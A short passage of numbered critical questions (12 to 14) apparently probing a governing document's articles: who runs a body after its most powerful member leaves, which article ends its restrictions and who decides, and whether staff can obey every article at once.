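12. Who would run the body on the day after its most powerful member left?
13. Which article ends the restrictions, and who decides that its conditions have been met?
14. Can the staff obey every article at once?
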